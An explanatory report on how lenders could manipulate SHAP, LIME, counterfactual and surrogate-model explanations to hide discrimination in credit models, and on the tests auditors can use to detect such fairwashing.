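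A company would normally defend its substitute by showing that it makes nearly the same decisions as the real model, but a substitute that does so can still hide a lot of discrimination. Suppose a bank's model approves 350 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A substitute that makes the same decisions but approves another 50 women would have a gap of only 10 points and would agree with the real model on 95% of applicants. All 50 errors concern women whom the bank refused, so the substitute is wrong about one in five of the refused women, who are also the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

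Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program that searches for short rule lists that agree closely with the real model and have a small gap between groups. They applied it to groups of people who might sue over the decisions of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They kept only rule lists with at most half the original gap, then chose the one that agreed best with the random forest.

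| Data | Gap in the real model | Gap in the substitute | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 census, men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 91% |
| Florida defendants, by race | 17 points | 8 points | 75% |

They then used an auditing program to rank the features in each model by importance. In the census data, sex fell from second place in the real model to last in the substitute. In the defendants' data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth, but that substitute would be hard to defend in practice because its decisions differ from the real model's in one case in four.

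The company had even more freedom when it explained decisions one at a time. The researchers selected 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the census model and for whom it showed a clear gap between men and women with similar records. For every one of them, the program found a readable rule list that gave the same prediction but showed no gap between those men and women. Each woman would receive that list as the explanation for her decision.

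Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the work in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), with four data sets, four types of complicated model and four measures of unfairness. This time their main substitutes were logistic regressions, which are weighted sums of features converted into probabilities. Substitutes with less than half the real model's unfairness agreed with it on more than 92% of cases in the census data, 96% in the bank marketing data, 81% in COMPAS and 90% in a set of Taiwanese credit card records. The credit card result is less striking because the real models' predictions differed by only 2 or 3 percentage points between men and women.

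An auditor might try to expose a substitute by testing it on people outside the group it was made for, or by testing it again after the company updates its model. The 2021 study found that neither method worked reliably. Substitutes agreed with the company's model about as often for new people, and agreement often stayed high for different models. In one census example, a substitute made for a neural network agreed with it on 95% of cases and with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. Many misleading substitutes would therefore satisfy a rule that required a minimum level of agreement.

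### Picking one counterfactual out of a hundred

Counterfactual explanations, which the Court of Justice thought might be enough for Dun & Bradstreet's customer, also leave room for choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person in the German Credit data.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as reporting any counterfactual other than the one that ranks first under the provider's own criterion. In one of its invented examples, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. More than one change would have got her the loan.

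| What would have to be different | Features changed | Distance from her record |
|---|---|---|
| Male, earning €28,000 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Permanent job, earning €26,000, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A lender that prefers explanations with the fewest changes would have to report the one that mentions the applicant's sex. If it looks at both explanations first, it can say it prefers the smallest distance and report the other explanation. Both criteria are standard, and the second explanation is true. She could even follow it and get the loan without ever learning that being a man would have made it easier.

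Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor would notice. The provider generated ten counterfactuals for each person in the 1994 census data and said it reported the one with the fewest changes, but it avoided any that changed sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor, who had the code, the model and the seeds, found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. When the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the smallest distance, the auditor found discrepancies among the first 10. Many counterfactuals tie for the fewest changes, and the provider can choose freely among those without breaking its stated rule.

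Measuring quality did not reveal the cherry-picking either. The researchers paired searches that could change any feature with searches that could not change sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted search made fewer changes on average across 500 people. The software stops at the first counterfactual that works, so a narrower search sometimes finds a simple one sooner.

Rerunning a provider's code can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but it can't reveal what else the provider tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that providers declare their seeds in advance and that regulators agree on one procedure for each sector, such as banking.

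### What a fixed procedure would remove

Defenders of these methods can reply that much of the disagreement is harmless because LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals answer different questions. Hwang and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the baseline as part of the question, so two baselines can give different answers without either being wrong.

Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the contrast is their point, because the bank will choose which question to answer if the law does not specify one. The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest that a rule could state the question, then fix the method, software version, settings, data grouping and baseline before anyone sees a result. If the auditor also drew the sample and ran the software, the bank would lose most of the choices described so far.

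Such a rule would need a separate procedure for each type of model, or would have to exclude some models, because some SHAP programs work only for certain types. Like any rule that names a method, it would also help anyone building a deceptive model.

### The model itself remains a choice

A fixed procedure leaves the bank free to choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest to predict whether patients' diabetes would progress. The two models had similar accuracy, 71% and 74%, and made the same prediction for 94% of patients. Yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably, even for a patient on whom the models agreed. Fixing every setting of SHAP would not change this, because each explanation describes a different model.

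Counterfactuals also depend on the model. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient-boosted model also worked for a logistic regression that made the same decision. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while an equally good random forest had none.

An explanation may not even show whether a model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real cancer diagnoses, which it predicted with 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on random diagnoses. They found the two models' SHAP explanations hard to tell apart.

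A bank could use this freedom deliberately by training many models and keeping an accurate one with a convenient explanation. *X Hacking* (2024) tested this with ordinary software that trains and compares models automatically. The search found models that were more accurate than a starting model and reversed the SHAP pattern for that model's most important feature, so that high values of the feature counted in the opposite direction. According to the paper, such a search may not find a suitable model in a reasonable time. A small lender might not need such a search, since Hwang and colleagues found in 2026 that retraining with a new random seed generally changed explanations more on small data sets than on large ones.

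An examiner would find it hard to object to this kind of selection. Bordt and colleagues ask how she could argue that a neural network is inappropriate if it predicts well on the bank's own data. A rule could limit the choice by requiring a simple type of model. Hinns and colleagues point out that this would also make some false explanations detectable. For example, a lender that claims to use a linear model cannot truthfully say that a higher income helps women and hurts men. Many retail banks already use simple scorecards, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires them to.

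## How an auditor can check an explanation

An auditor receives a SHAP report from a bank in which sex has an attribution of zero for every refused applicant. The zero may be accurate, or it may come from invented numbers, a favourable seed or baseline, or a model designed to produce misleading SHAP values. Her ability to rule out each of these depends mostly on what the bank lets her see.

| Access | What she can catch | What she will probably miss |
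|---|---|---|
| The report alone | Numbers that don't add up, missing settings | Any careful lie |
| Queries to the model | Invented numbers, favourable seeds and settings | A model built to mislead the method, or a different model in daily use |
| The model and its data | Biased samples, features that matter only on unrealistic inputs, past decisions that the model does not reproduce | Models and explanations that the bank tried and discarded |
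| Code, parameters and training records as well | Components that recognise altered records, training aimed at the explanation | Anything the bank did not record |

### The report alone

SHAP attributions must add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its output for the baseline, so the auditor can check the sum. She can also check that the bank states the baseline, the version of SHAP and the units, but a bank that manipulates its explanations carefully will pass all of these checks.

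Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, argue that nobody can tell from a single decision and its explanation whether a company is lying about its reasons. They compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and gives another reason. A bank could automate this. Its model refuses an applicant because of her sex. Its software then builds a second model that ignores sex but also refuses her, and uses that model to explain the decision. She can check that the explanation describes her record and fits the decision, but it does both, and an honest bank could have given her the same explanation.

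A false explanation can lead to contradictions between cases. Suppose a bank tells a woman that it refused her a loan because she earns less than €30,000. A man with the same income and an otherwise identical record gets the loan, so the stated reason cannot be the whole reason. But neither applicant sees the other's file. In a test on the German Credit data, Le Merrer and Trédan found that a user who compared several explanations was unlikely to spot a contradiction in practical settings.

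The argument applies to someone who sees only the answers that a remote company chooses to send. An auditor who can run the model herself may still detect a manipulated explanation. An auditor may also detect one by submitting several cases that differ only in the suspected trait, just as one could test a bouncer by sending several people who differ only in that trait.

Customers or journalists could also pool their letters. Hinns and colleagues consider this approach for counterfactual explanations and conclude that detecting cherry-picking is infeasible under almost all realistic conditions if the company discloses nothing about its model or method. An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better explanation that the company withheld, but would have to search every explanation the company could have produced to rule it out.

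### Recomputing the explanation

An auditor with query access can run the explanation software herself, using her own settings and several random seeds. If the bank's figures fall well outside the range of her results, the bank has to explain the difference. Hinns and colleagues recommend testing how much an explanation changes with the seed and, where randomness is unavoidable, combining the results from several seeds.

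The auditor should also draw the baseline sample of people from the bank's full records, because a sample chosen by the bank may have the hidden bias that Laberge and colleagues demonstrated. But their attack hides only one feature at a time, and they did not design it for the conditional version of SHAP or for the tree mode that needs no background data. An auditor who has a tree-based model's file can therefore use that mode to run SHAP without a baseline sample from the bank.

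*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tested how well statistical tests can detect samples that a company has doctored to make its model look fairer. The tests easily detected methods that changed people's individual characteristics, but missed subtler methods on three data sets. On one data set, a company could doctor a sample of 10% of the records without detection, but not a sample of 20%, so an auditor who cannot draw the sample herself should ask for a large one.

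Recomputing does not help against a rigged model, which misleads the auditor's software as easily as the bank's.

### Comparing several methods

Slack and colleagues found that running LIME on a model built to mislead SHAP sometimes reveals the hidden feature. But agreement between the two methods proves little, and they often disagree even when nobody has manipulated the model.

Chauhan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP in SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They tested it on the COMPAS data against rigged models whose detectors recognised altered records with varying success. SHLIME's explanations stayed accurate more than 80% of the time until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75. Above that score, their accuracy fell, though more gradually than that of LIME's explanations.

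These rigged models targeted LIME or SHAP, and nobody has yet tested SHLIME against a model built to mislead it. Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values is also a poor way to combine them. If either method gives race a value of zero, the product is zero, however large the other value is. If both values are negative, the product is positive, so it no longer shows the direction of the effect. An auditor would learn more by reading the LIME and SHAP charts side by side.

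### Checking a substitute model by subgroup

A simple substitute model can agree closely with the real one overall and still hide discrimination, so *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) measures the agreement separately for each group. The table shows each group's agreement in the previous section's example, where the substitute approved 50 women whom the bank's model had refused.

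| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The model approves | 350 | 250 |
| The substitute approves, out of these | 350 (100%) | 250 (100%) |
| The model refuses | 150 | 250 |
| The substitute approves, out of these | 0 (0%) | 50 (20%) |

An auditor can identify the substitute from the last row, because all of the substitute's errors favour women. The detection method, FRAUD-Detect, summarises the differences between the groups as one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and flags a substitute if it exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs only the two models' decisions on the people concerned.

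The threshold cannot be zero, because an honest substitute also makes an unfair model look somewhat fairer. Suppose a substitute approves 95% of the people whom the model approves and 5% of those whom it refuses, in both groups. If the model's gap between men and women is 20 percentage points, the substitute's gap is

$$0.20 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 0.18,$$

or 18 points. Two points have disappeared although the substitute makes errors at the same rate for men and women.

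Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues then assumed that the company knows about the test and tries to evade it. One of their models for the COMPAS data had a gap of 21.4 points between racial groups. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a substitute with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest substitute that passed had a gap of 10.7 points, so the company could still hide half the real gap. The test also applies only to substitute models and cannot check a SHAP report.

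Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that an auditor calculate the smallest and largest gaps among all substitutes that agree closely with the real model. If the range is wide, the bank could have chosen its substitute for its small gap, so that gap is weak evidence about the real model.

### Using only realistic inputs

A rigged model behaves harmlessly only on unrealistic inputs, so the auditor could use a method that avoids them. The conditional version of SHAP averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's values for the features already included in the calculation. The next table shows the results of both versions of SHAP for an applicant from the town in the first section who belongs to the protected group, lives in the district and applied online. The baseline is the whole town, where half the residents belong to the group, and half of both members and non-members applied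 online.

| Model | Version of SHAP | Group | District | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Unconditional | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Rigged | Unconditional | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Open | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rigged | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional version assigns no credit to the decoy feature, applying online. But it also produces identical explanations for the open model and the rigged one, and would do so for all sixteen models that make the same decisions about real residents, including one that uses only the district. The conditional version makes the explanation harder to manipulate, but the auditor can no longer use it to tell whether the model uses the protected characteristic or its proxy.

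In the rigged model, applying online matters only when the software uses records that nobody in the town could have. This difference between the two versions is a good reason to examine how the model scores such records, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because the scores may be arbitrary even in a model that nobody rigged.

The conditional version needs an extra model of how the features are related. If the bank supplies that model, it has another way to influence the result. If the auditor builds the model herself and it is poor, some of her inputs will still look artificial.

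Popoola and Sheppard claim more broadly that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly without assumptions about cause and effect. This is certainly true if the auditor has only the town's past decisions. If she can query the model, she can learn more by changing one input and holding the other fixed. But in this town, any such change produces an unrealistic record, and a rigged model gives misleading outputs on unrealistic records.

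### What an honest SHAP chart may not reveal

Even if the bank is honest and the software runs correctly, the attributions may not answer the auditor's question. People often try to use SHAP to tell whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the model's output, or whether the output responds to small changes in the feature at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models, such as neural networks, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing on either question.

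The proof uses two properties of SHAP attributions, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the adding-up rule. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For a model that uses only income, income's attribution must therefore be the applicant's score minus the average baseline score. The example below compares two such models, with a single baseline person who earns €20,000.

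| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 (baseline) | 580 | 580 |
| €49,000 | 599 | 601 |
| €50,000 (applicant) | 600 | 600 |
| €51,000 | 601 | 599 |

Income gets an attribution of 20 in both models, yet a small raise would improve the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B. If model A instead gave the baseline person 560 points, income's attribution would double to 40, even though nothing had changed near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the applicant.

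They express the result as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose a test reads the attribution and decides whether the model's output rises or falls with income. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly recognises a rising model, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly recognises a falling one, each in the worst case. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

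Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. SHAP performed close to random guessing on both questions in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tabular data sets. The networks were small and the researchers examined 20 cases per data set, so the results do not settle how SHAP would perform on a bank's model.

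The theorem does not cover every case. SHAP gives the right answer for a linear model or an ordinary scorecard. The proof applies only to features with many possible values, such as income or age, and not to yes/no features. An auditor who knows more about the model's structure may also draw conclusions that the attributions alone do not support.

If an unconditional SHAP chart gives sex a clearly non-zero value, an auditor can still conclude that the model uses sex somewhere, though possibly only on unrealistic records, but a zero value does not show that the model ignores sex.

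The most useful exception is to query the model directly. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing a feature within a range $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. She tries $n$ random changes and looks for one that does. If the model's output never changes faster than a rate $L$, her chance of finding a real effect is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

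With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries give the auditor a 92% chance of success. Effects that depend on several features at once are much harder to find. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that with ten features, the auditor would need roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. The guarantee also fails for models made of decision trees, because their output can jump within a range so narrow that random queries miss it.

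*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid this. The finding supports grouping related features, as Nair and colleagues did with arrears.

### Code, parameters and training records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that query access is not enough for a serious audit of any AI system. With queries alone, an auditor sees only how the system responds to the inputs she tries, and she cannot examine its components separately. With access to the parameters, she can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the company's internal test results. To address companies' fears of leaks,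 they propose that auditors work on secure premises or through controlled interfaces.

An auditor who read the code would detect the manipulation in the models that Slack and colleagues built, because these contain a separate component for recognising altered records. The neural networks that Heo and colleagues retrained to give innocent-looking explanations would pass the same check, because retraining changed only their parameters.

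For such networks, the training records are more useful. As Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) explain in *ExpProof*, a company that trains a model to give innocent-looking explanations usually adds a term for this to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. An auditor can look for that term. She should also look for entries in the training data that match no real customer, because a company could instead rig the model by adding artificial entries with harmless outcomes and then using ordinary training software.

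The auditor also has to confirm that the bank uses the model it gave her. She can draw decisions at random from those that customers received and rerun them. If the bank had used another model for decisions that come out differently in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 would include at least one of these with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

This test cannot distinguish between two models that make the same decisions about real people. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a digital fingerprint of the model file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and a record of which file the bank's system was running on each date.

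If the auditor can only query the model remotely, the company might give her different answers than it gives customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking the answers against a second source, even if that source contains errors. In its simulations, companies altered just enough answers to reach a common fairness threshold. The check caught 80% of those that altered answers at random, 57% of those that shifted scores, and 37% of those that made as few changes as possible. A company that wanted to cheat would presumably choose the last strategy. For a bank, letters collected from customers could serve as the second source.

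### Proving the calculation without revealing the model

Banks often refuse to disclose their models because they regard them as trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves she is eligible for an income-based benefit while keeping her income confidential.

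Yadav and colleagues applied this idea to LIME in a system called ExpProof, which works as follows.

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model. This is a string that reveals nothing about the model's parameters but fits no other set of parameters. The bank can commit to LIME's settings in the same way or publish them.
2. The bank also commits to a random number. The applicant sends her own random number with her application, and the two together determine which altered copies LIME uses.
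3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof that both come from the committed model.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the parameters.

The bank can no longer explain one model while deciding with another. It also cannot rerun LIME until it gets a convenient result, because it does not control the applicant's random number.

The proofs took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. LIME used 300 altered copies instead of its default of 5,000. A large bank model would need much more computation.

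The proof certifies only that LIME ran correctly on the committed model, not that the explanation is relevant to real decisions. A bank could commit to one of Slack and colleagues' rigged models, and the applicant would receive a valid proof that LIME gave race a coefficient of zero. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent this kind of manipulation, and suggest adding a proof of training, which shows that the model came from a stated training procedure.

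*ZKBoost* (2026) describes a way to prove how an XGBoost model was trained. The company commits to a data set and proves that running the training algorithm on it produces the model, without revealing either the data or the model. This would catch a company that edited the model after training or changed the training algorithm. Somebody still has to inspect the data, because the company could have added artificial records before committing to it.

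### When the bank does not have the evidence

Many of these checks assume that the bank can hand over the evidence. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. An AI-assisted decision may pass through a software supplier, a cloud service, a separate model provider and the bank's own rules, with each company holding part of the record.

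Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. Suppliers also update hosted models, so a system the bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Jankov and Piernot warn that if nobody recorded the changes, it can be impossible to establish which configuration produced a disputed decision.

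An auditor can rerun a bank's past decisions through the model it has shown her, but a mismatch can have more than one cause. If 20 out of 300 decisions come out differently, the bank may have shown her a false model, or its supplier may have updated the real one without keeping the old version. Even an honest bank cannot prove which happened. It needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep every version used for decisions and give auditors access to them. The bank has the most leverage to demand these terms before it buys the system.

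## Which properties an audit should establish, and how to test them

An auditor who can query a bank's model can test its decisions for discrimination directly, without needing the bank's explanations, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. Some of her tests will resemble LIME or SHAP, but she chooses what they measure and designs and runs them herself.

What an audit tests should depend on the purpose of the rule. Equality law forbids decisions based on race or sex, so the auditor needs to know whether the model uses a protected characteristic or reconstructs one from proxies. The US duty to give reasons for a refusal does little good unless the stated reasons are the ones that led to it. Advice to an applicant helps only if following it would change the decision. A right to contest decisions requires a way to get errors corrected.

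| Property | Direct test | Data and access | How the test can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not use a protected characteristic | Read the list of inputs, then change the characteristic together with whatever normally changes with it | Input list, queries, real records that include the characteristic | The altered record is unrealistic |
| The model does not rebuild the characteristic from proxies | Look for parts of the model that match the characteristic and measure their effect on the output | Code, and the characteristic for a sample of real people | Many weak proxies act together, or a match arises by chance |
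| The stated reasons are the ones that counted | Change the stated factors and keep the rest, then do the reverse | Queries, the applicant's record and her letter | Two factors were each enough for a refusal |
| The suggested change would alter the decision | Submit the changed record, then vary what else may change before she reapplies | Queries to the model in daily use | The bank replaces the model |
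| The person can contest an error | Correct a known error and see whether the bank reverses the decision | Recorded values, queries, complaint files | The bank's review exists only on paper |

### What unequal outcomes prove

The simplest test for discrimination compares approval rates between groups. It requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives.

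Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least €30,000 and rejects everyone else. In a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 700 men and 500 women earn that much, so the approval rates are 70% and 50%. The model does not use sex as an input, and a man and a woman with the same income always get the same decision, so the whole gap comes from the difference in incomes.

The bank may still have to justify its threshold where the law recognises indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. But *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparing outcomes cannot establish direct discrimination, which depends on the reason for the treatment. Unlike indirect discrimination, direct discrimination generally cannot be justified under EU law, even if the characteristic is useful for prediction. The Court of Justice ruled in 2011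 that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, although it helps to predict claims.

An auditor can get closer to the reason by comparing people who have the same legitimate features. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test that removes the parts of a ranking and of the protected characteristic that legitimate features explain, then checks whether the remainders are related. In the income example, nothing would remain. But the auditor has to decide which features are legitimate, and in the bank's town she could not treat the district as one of them, because everyone who lives there belongs to the protected group and she would have nobody to compare them with.

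A fair model can also look biased by chance when a group is small. The four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, flags any group whose approval rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If a fair model approves half of all applicants, a group of ten will have three or fewer approvals about 17% of the time, which is enough to trigger the flag. Ferrara therefore recommends statistical tests that account for group size and show when a group is too small for any conclusion.

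Equal outcomes can also hide discrimination. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank that uses postcodes to favour white applicants and masks this by also offering loans to people who showed little interest in them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 people apply from a mainly white area and 100 from a mainly black one, and half of each group are keen to borrow. The bank makes offers to the 50 keen applicants in the first area and the 50 reluctant ones in the second. The offer rate is 50% in both areas, but most of the people who take up a loan will be white.

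### Changing the protected characteristic

A model does not use a protected characteristic if its output is the same for any two records that differ only in that characteristic. An auditor can test this by changing the characteristic in a real applicant's record and resubmitting it, but this test can go wrong, as the rigged model for the bank's town shows.

That model outputs A (group membership) when A equals P (living in the district), which is the case for every real resident, and otherwise outputs Z (applying online). An output of 1 means refusal, so the model refuses every member of the group and accepts everyone else, yet SHAP gave all three features the same credit. These are the results of direct tests on the applicant (1,1,1).

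| What the auditor changes | Record submitted | Occurs in the town | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1,1,1) | Yes | 1 |
| Group only | (0,1,1) | No | 1 |
| District only | (1,0,1) | No | 1 |
| Online application only | (1,1,0) | Yes | 1 |
| Group and district | (0,0,1) | Yes | 0 |

Changing her group alone has no effect, so an auditor who stopped there would clear the model. Like SHAP, this test failed because it used a record that nobody in the town could have. Changing her group and district together produces a realistic record, and the model's decision changes from refusal to acceptance.

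Limiting the definition to realistic records would let every model satisfy it, even one that directly outputs A, because no two real people in this town differ only in their group. Changing group and district together shows that the decision depends on group, district or both, but the auditor has to read the code to find out which.

Testing many applicants would expose this model, because changing A alone turns a refusal into an acceptance for a group member who applied offline. But a different model could still pass if the town had a second perfect proxy, such as which branch of the bank people use. That model could refuse anyone for whom at least two of the three linked features equal 1. It would make the same decisions about real people, and changing any one feature would never alter the decision for anybody. SHAP would do better than the simple test because it also changes features in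 combination. With an accepted resident's record as the baseline, it would give group membership a third of the credit for a refusal.

*FlipTest* (2019) describes a way to change related features together when nobody knows in advance which ones are related. It uses a statistical technique called optimal transport to match people in one group with realistic counterparts in the other, then lists those whose decision differs from their counterpart's. In the bank's town, this would pair members with non-members and show a different decision for every pair.

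A different decision in such a pair does not prove that the model used the characteristic. In the income example, matching women to men by their rank in the income distribution would pair 200 refused women with accepted men. These men earn more than the women, and the model applies its rule correctly to both. *FlipTest* therefore also reports which features differ most between people who receive a different decision from their counterparts and those counterparts, and the auditor has to judge whether the differences are legitimate.

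Philosophers and statisticians cited by Weerts and colleagues have a deeper objection to such tests. They argue that race and sex are social categories that shape a person's whole life, so it makes little sense to change one and hold everything else fixed. Defenders reply that auditors who use the method must state exactly what they are changing. Courts routinely compare a claimant with a hypothetical person who lacks the characteristic, so an auditor gathering evidence for a court can hardly avoid the method.

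### Finding proxies

Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, whether the inputs could reveal the characteristic, from proxy use, whether the model uses this to someone's disadvantage. For example, software can often predict skin colour from a photograph, but this does not mean that every face recognition system uses skin colour to disadvantage people.

Datta and colleagues turn these ideas into a definition. They break a model's code into components, such as the condition "lives in one of these postcodes". A component $C$ is a proxy for a characteristic $T$ if each reveals the other, measured by

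$$d(C,T) = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid T) + H(T \mid C)}{H(C,T)}.$$

$H(C \mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $C$ once $T$ is known, and $H(C,T)$ is the uncertainty about both. The measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if $C$ and $T$ are unrelated. The component's influence is the probability that replacing one random person's value for it with another's changes the output. A model has proxy use if any component exceeds chosen thresholds on both measures.

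The measure works in both directions to avoid false alarms. For example, a postcode may reveal an applicant's ethnic group, but a bank that lends in one mainly white area and one mainly black area does not use that information. The component "lives in one of these two areas" reveals nothing about ethnic group, so it does not count as a proxy.

In the bank's town, half the residents are in the group, and half of each group applies online. The rigged model therefore gives A and P an influence of 0.25 each and Z an influence of zero. The influences of A and P add up to 0.5 in all sixteen models that make the same decisions about real residents. The owner can shift influence from the group to the district, but both are perfect proxies, so the test catches the model either way. With the second perfect proxy, the owner could reduce the influence of every individual input to zero. The auditor would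 then have to examine larger parts of the code that combine several inputs.

Datta and colleagues' method examines a model's code because, as they prove, no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. One requirement is that a model that uses the characteristic openly counts as using it. Another is that the model still counts if the bank replaces the characteristic with a perfect prediction of it. A model for the bank's town that outputs 1 whenever A and P differ shows the conflict. It uses A, but if the bank replaces A with its perfect predictor P, the model compares P with itself, so it always outputs 0 and uses nothing.

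Their method also requires each person's protected characteristic, which a bank may never have collected. It assumes that the bank cooperates and supplies accurate information, which is a serious limitation in an adversarial audit. It can miss many weak proxies that together have a large effect. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) warns of the opposite problem, that some algorithms make slight use of every available feature, and suggests that auditors start with the largest effects.

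Auditors without the code can still test proxy capacity by training a model to predict the characteristic from the bank's inputs. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the bank, so the test can find the same kinds of patterns. In their example, a school used to admit only boys. Attendance alone may reveal little about an applicant's sex, but attendance and age together may reveal it completely.

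Average measures can miss a proxy that works for only some people. In the 1994 US census data that Weerts and colleagues examined, the association between sex and a person's relationship to the head of the household was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the "husband" category contained 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contained 2,328 women and three men. A search through many categories will also find matches that arose by chance. All 23 people born in Laos were in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but 23 people are too few to establish much.

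Even a perfect statistical match may not settle the legal question. In EU law, using a proxy can be direct discrimination if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. British courts look for an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic, and the district would probably meet that test. Weerts and colleagues suggest that courts also ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the characteristic. The applicant might then have to show that she lives in the district because of her group. The proxy must also have significantly influenced the decision. Weerts and colleagues intend their tests to flag possible discrimination, and warn against treating a pass as certification that a model does not discriminate.

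### Checking the stated reasons

Bordt and colleagues mention necessity and sufficiency among the checks an examiner can run on an explanation. A stated reason was necessary if the decision would have been different without it. It was sufficient if the decision would have stayed the same whatever realistic values the other features took.

Suppose the bank writes to applicant (1,1,1) that it refused her because she applied online. The auditor resubmits the applicant's record as an offline application, and the model still refuses it, so the reason was not necessary. The auditor then keeps the application online and changes both group and district. The model accepts it, so the reason was not sufficient either, and the bank's letter is false. The same two tests show that group and district together were both necessary and sufficient for the refusal.

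A true reason can fail either the necessity check or the sufficiency check. Suppose a bank automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and anyone who earns less than €15,000. It would still refuse an applicant with both problems if one of them disappeared, so neither reason is necessary, though each is sufficient. If the bank instead refused only applicants with both problems, each reason would be necessary but not sufficient. The auditor should therefore reject a reason only if it fails both checks, and should test combinations of reasons as well as single ones.

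These checks can show that a reason is false but cannot rank the true reasons, so they do not replace the comparison groups in the US rules.

### Checking the suggested change

The simplest test of a suggested change is to make it in the applicant's record and resubmit the record, but hardly any applicant will reapply with exactly that record. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank tells her that she would get the loan with a balance of $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it, which will take two years, so her age and income will also have changed when she reapplies.

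She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and has a higher income, and that a balance above $14,000 would do no harm. Neither has to be true of a complicated model. Günther and colleagues therefore define two further conditions. With $f$ for the model's score, $t$ for the pass mark and $x_C$ for the suggested record, the suggestion is stable if there are limits $l$ and $u$ around $x_C$ such that

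$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{for every record } x \text{ with } l < x < u.$$

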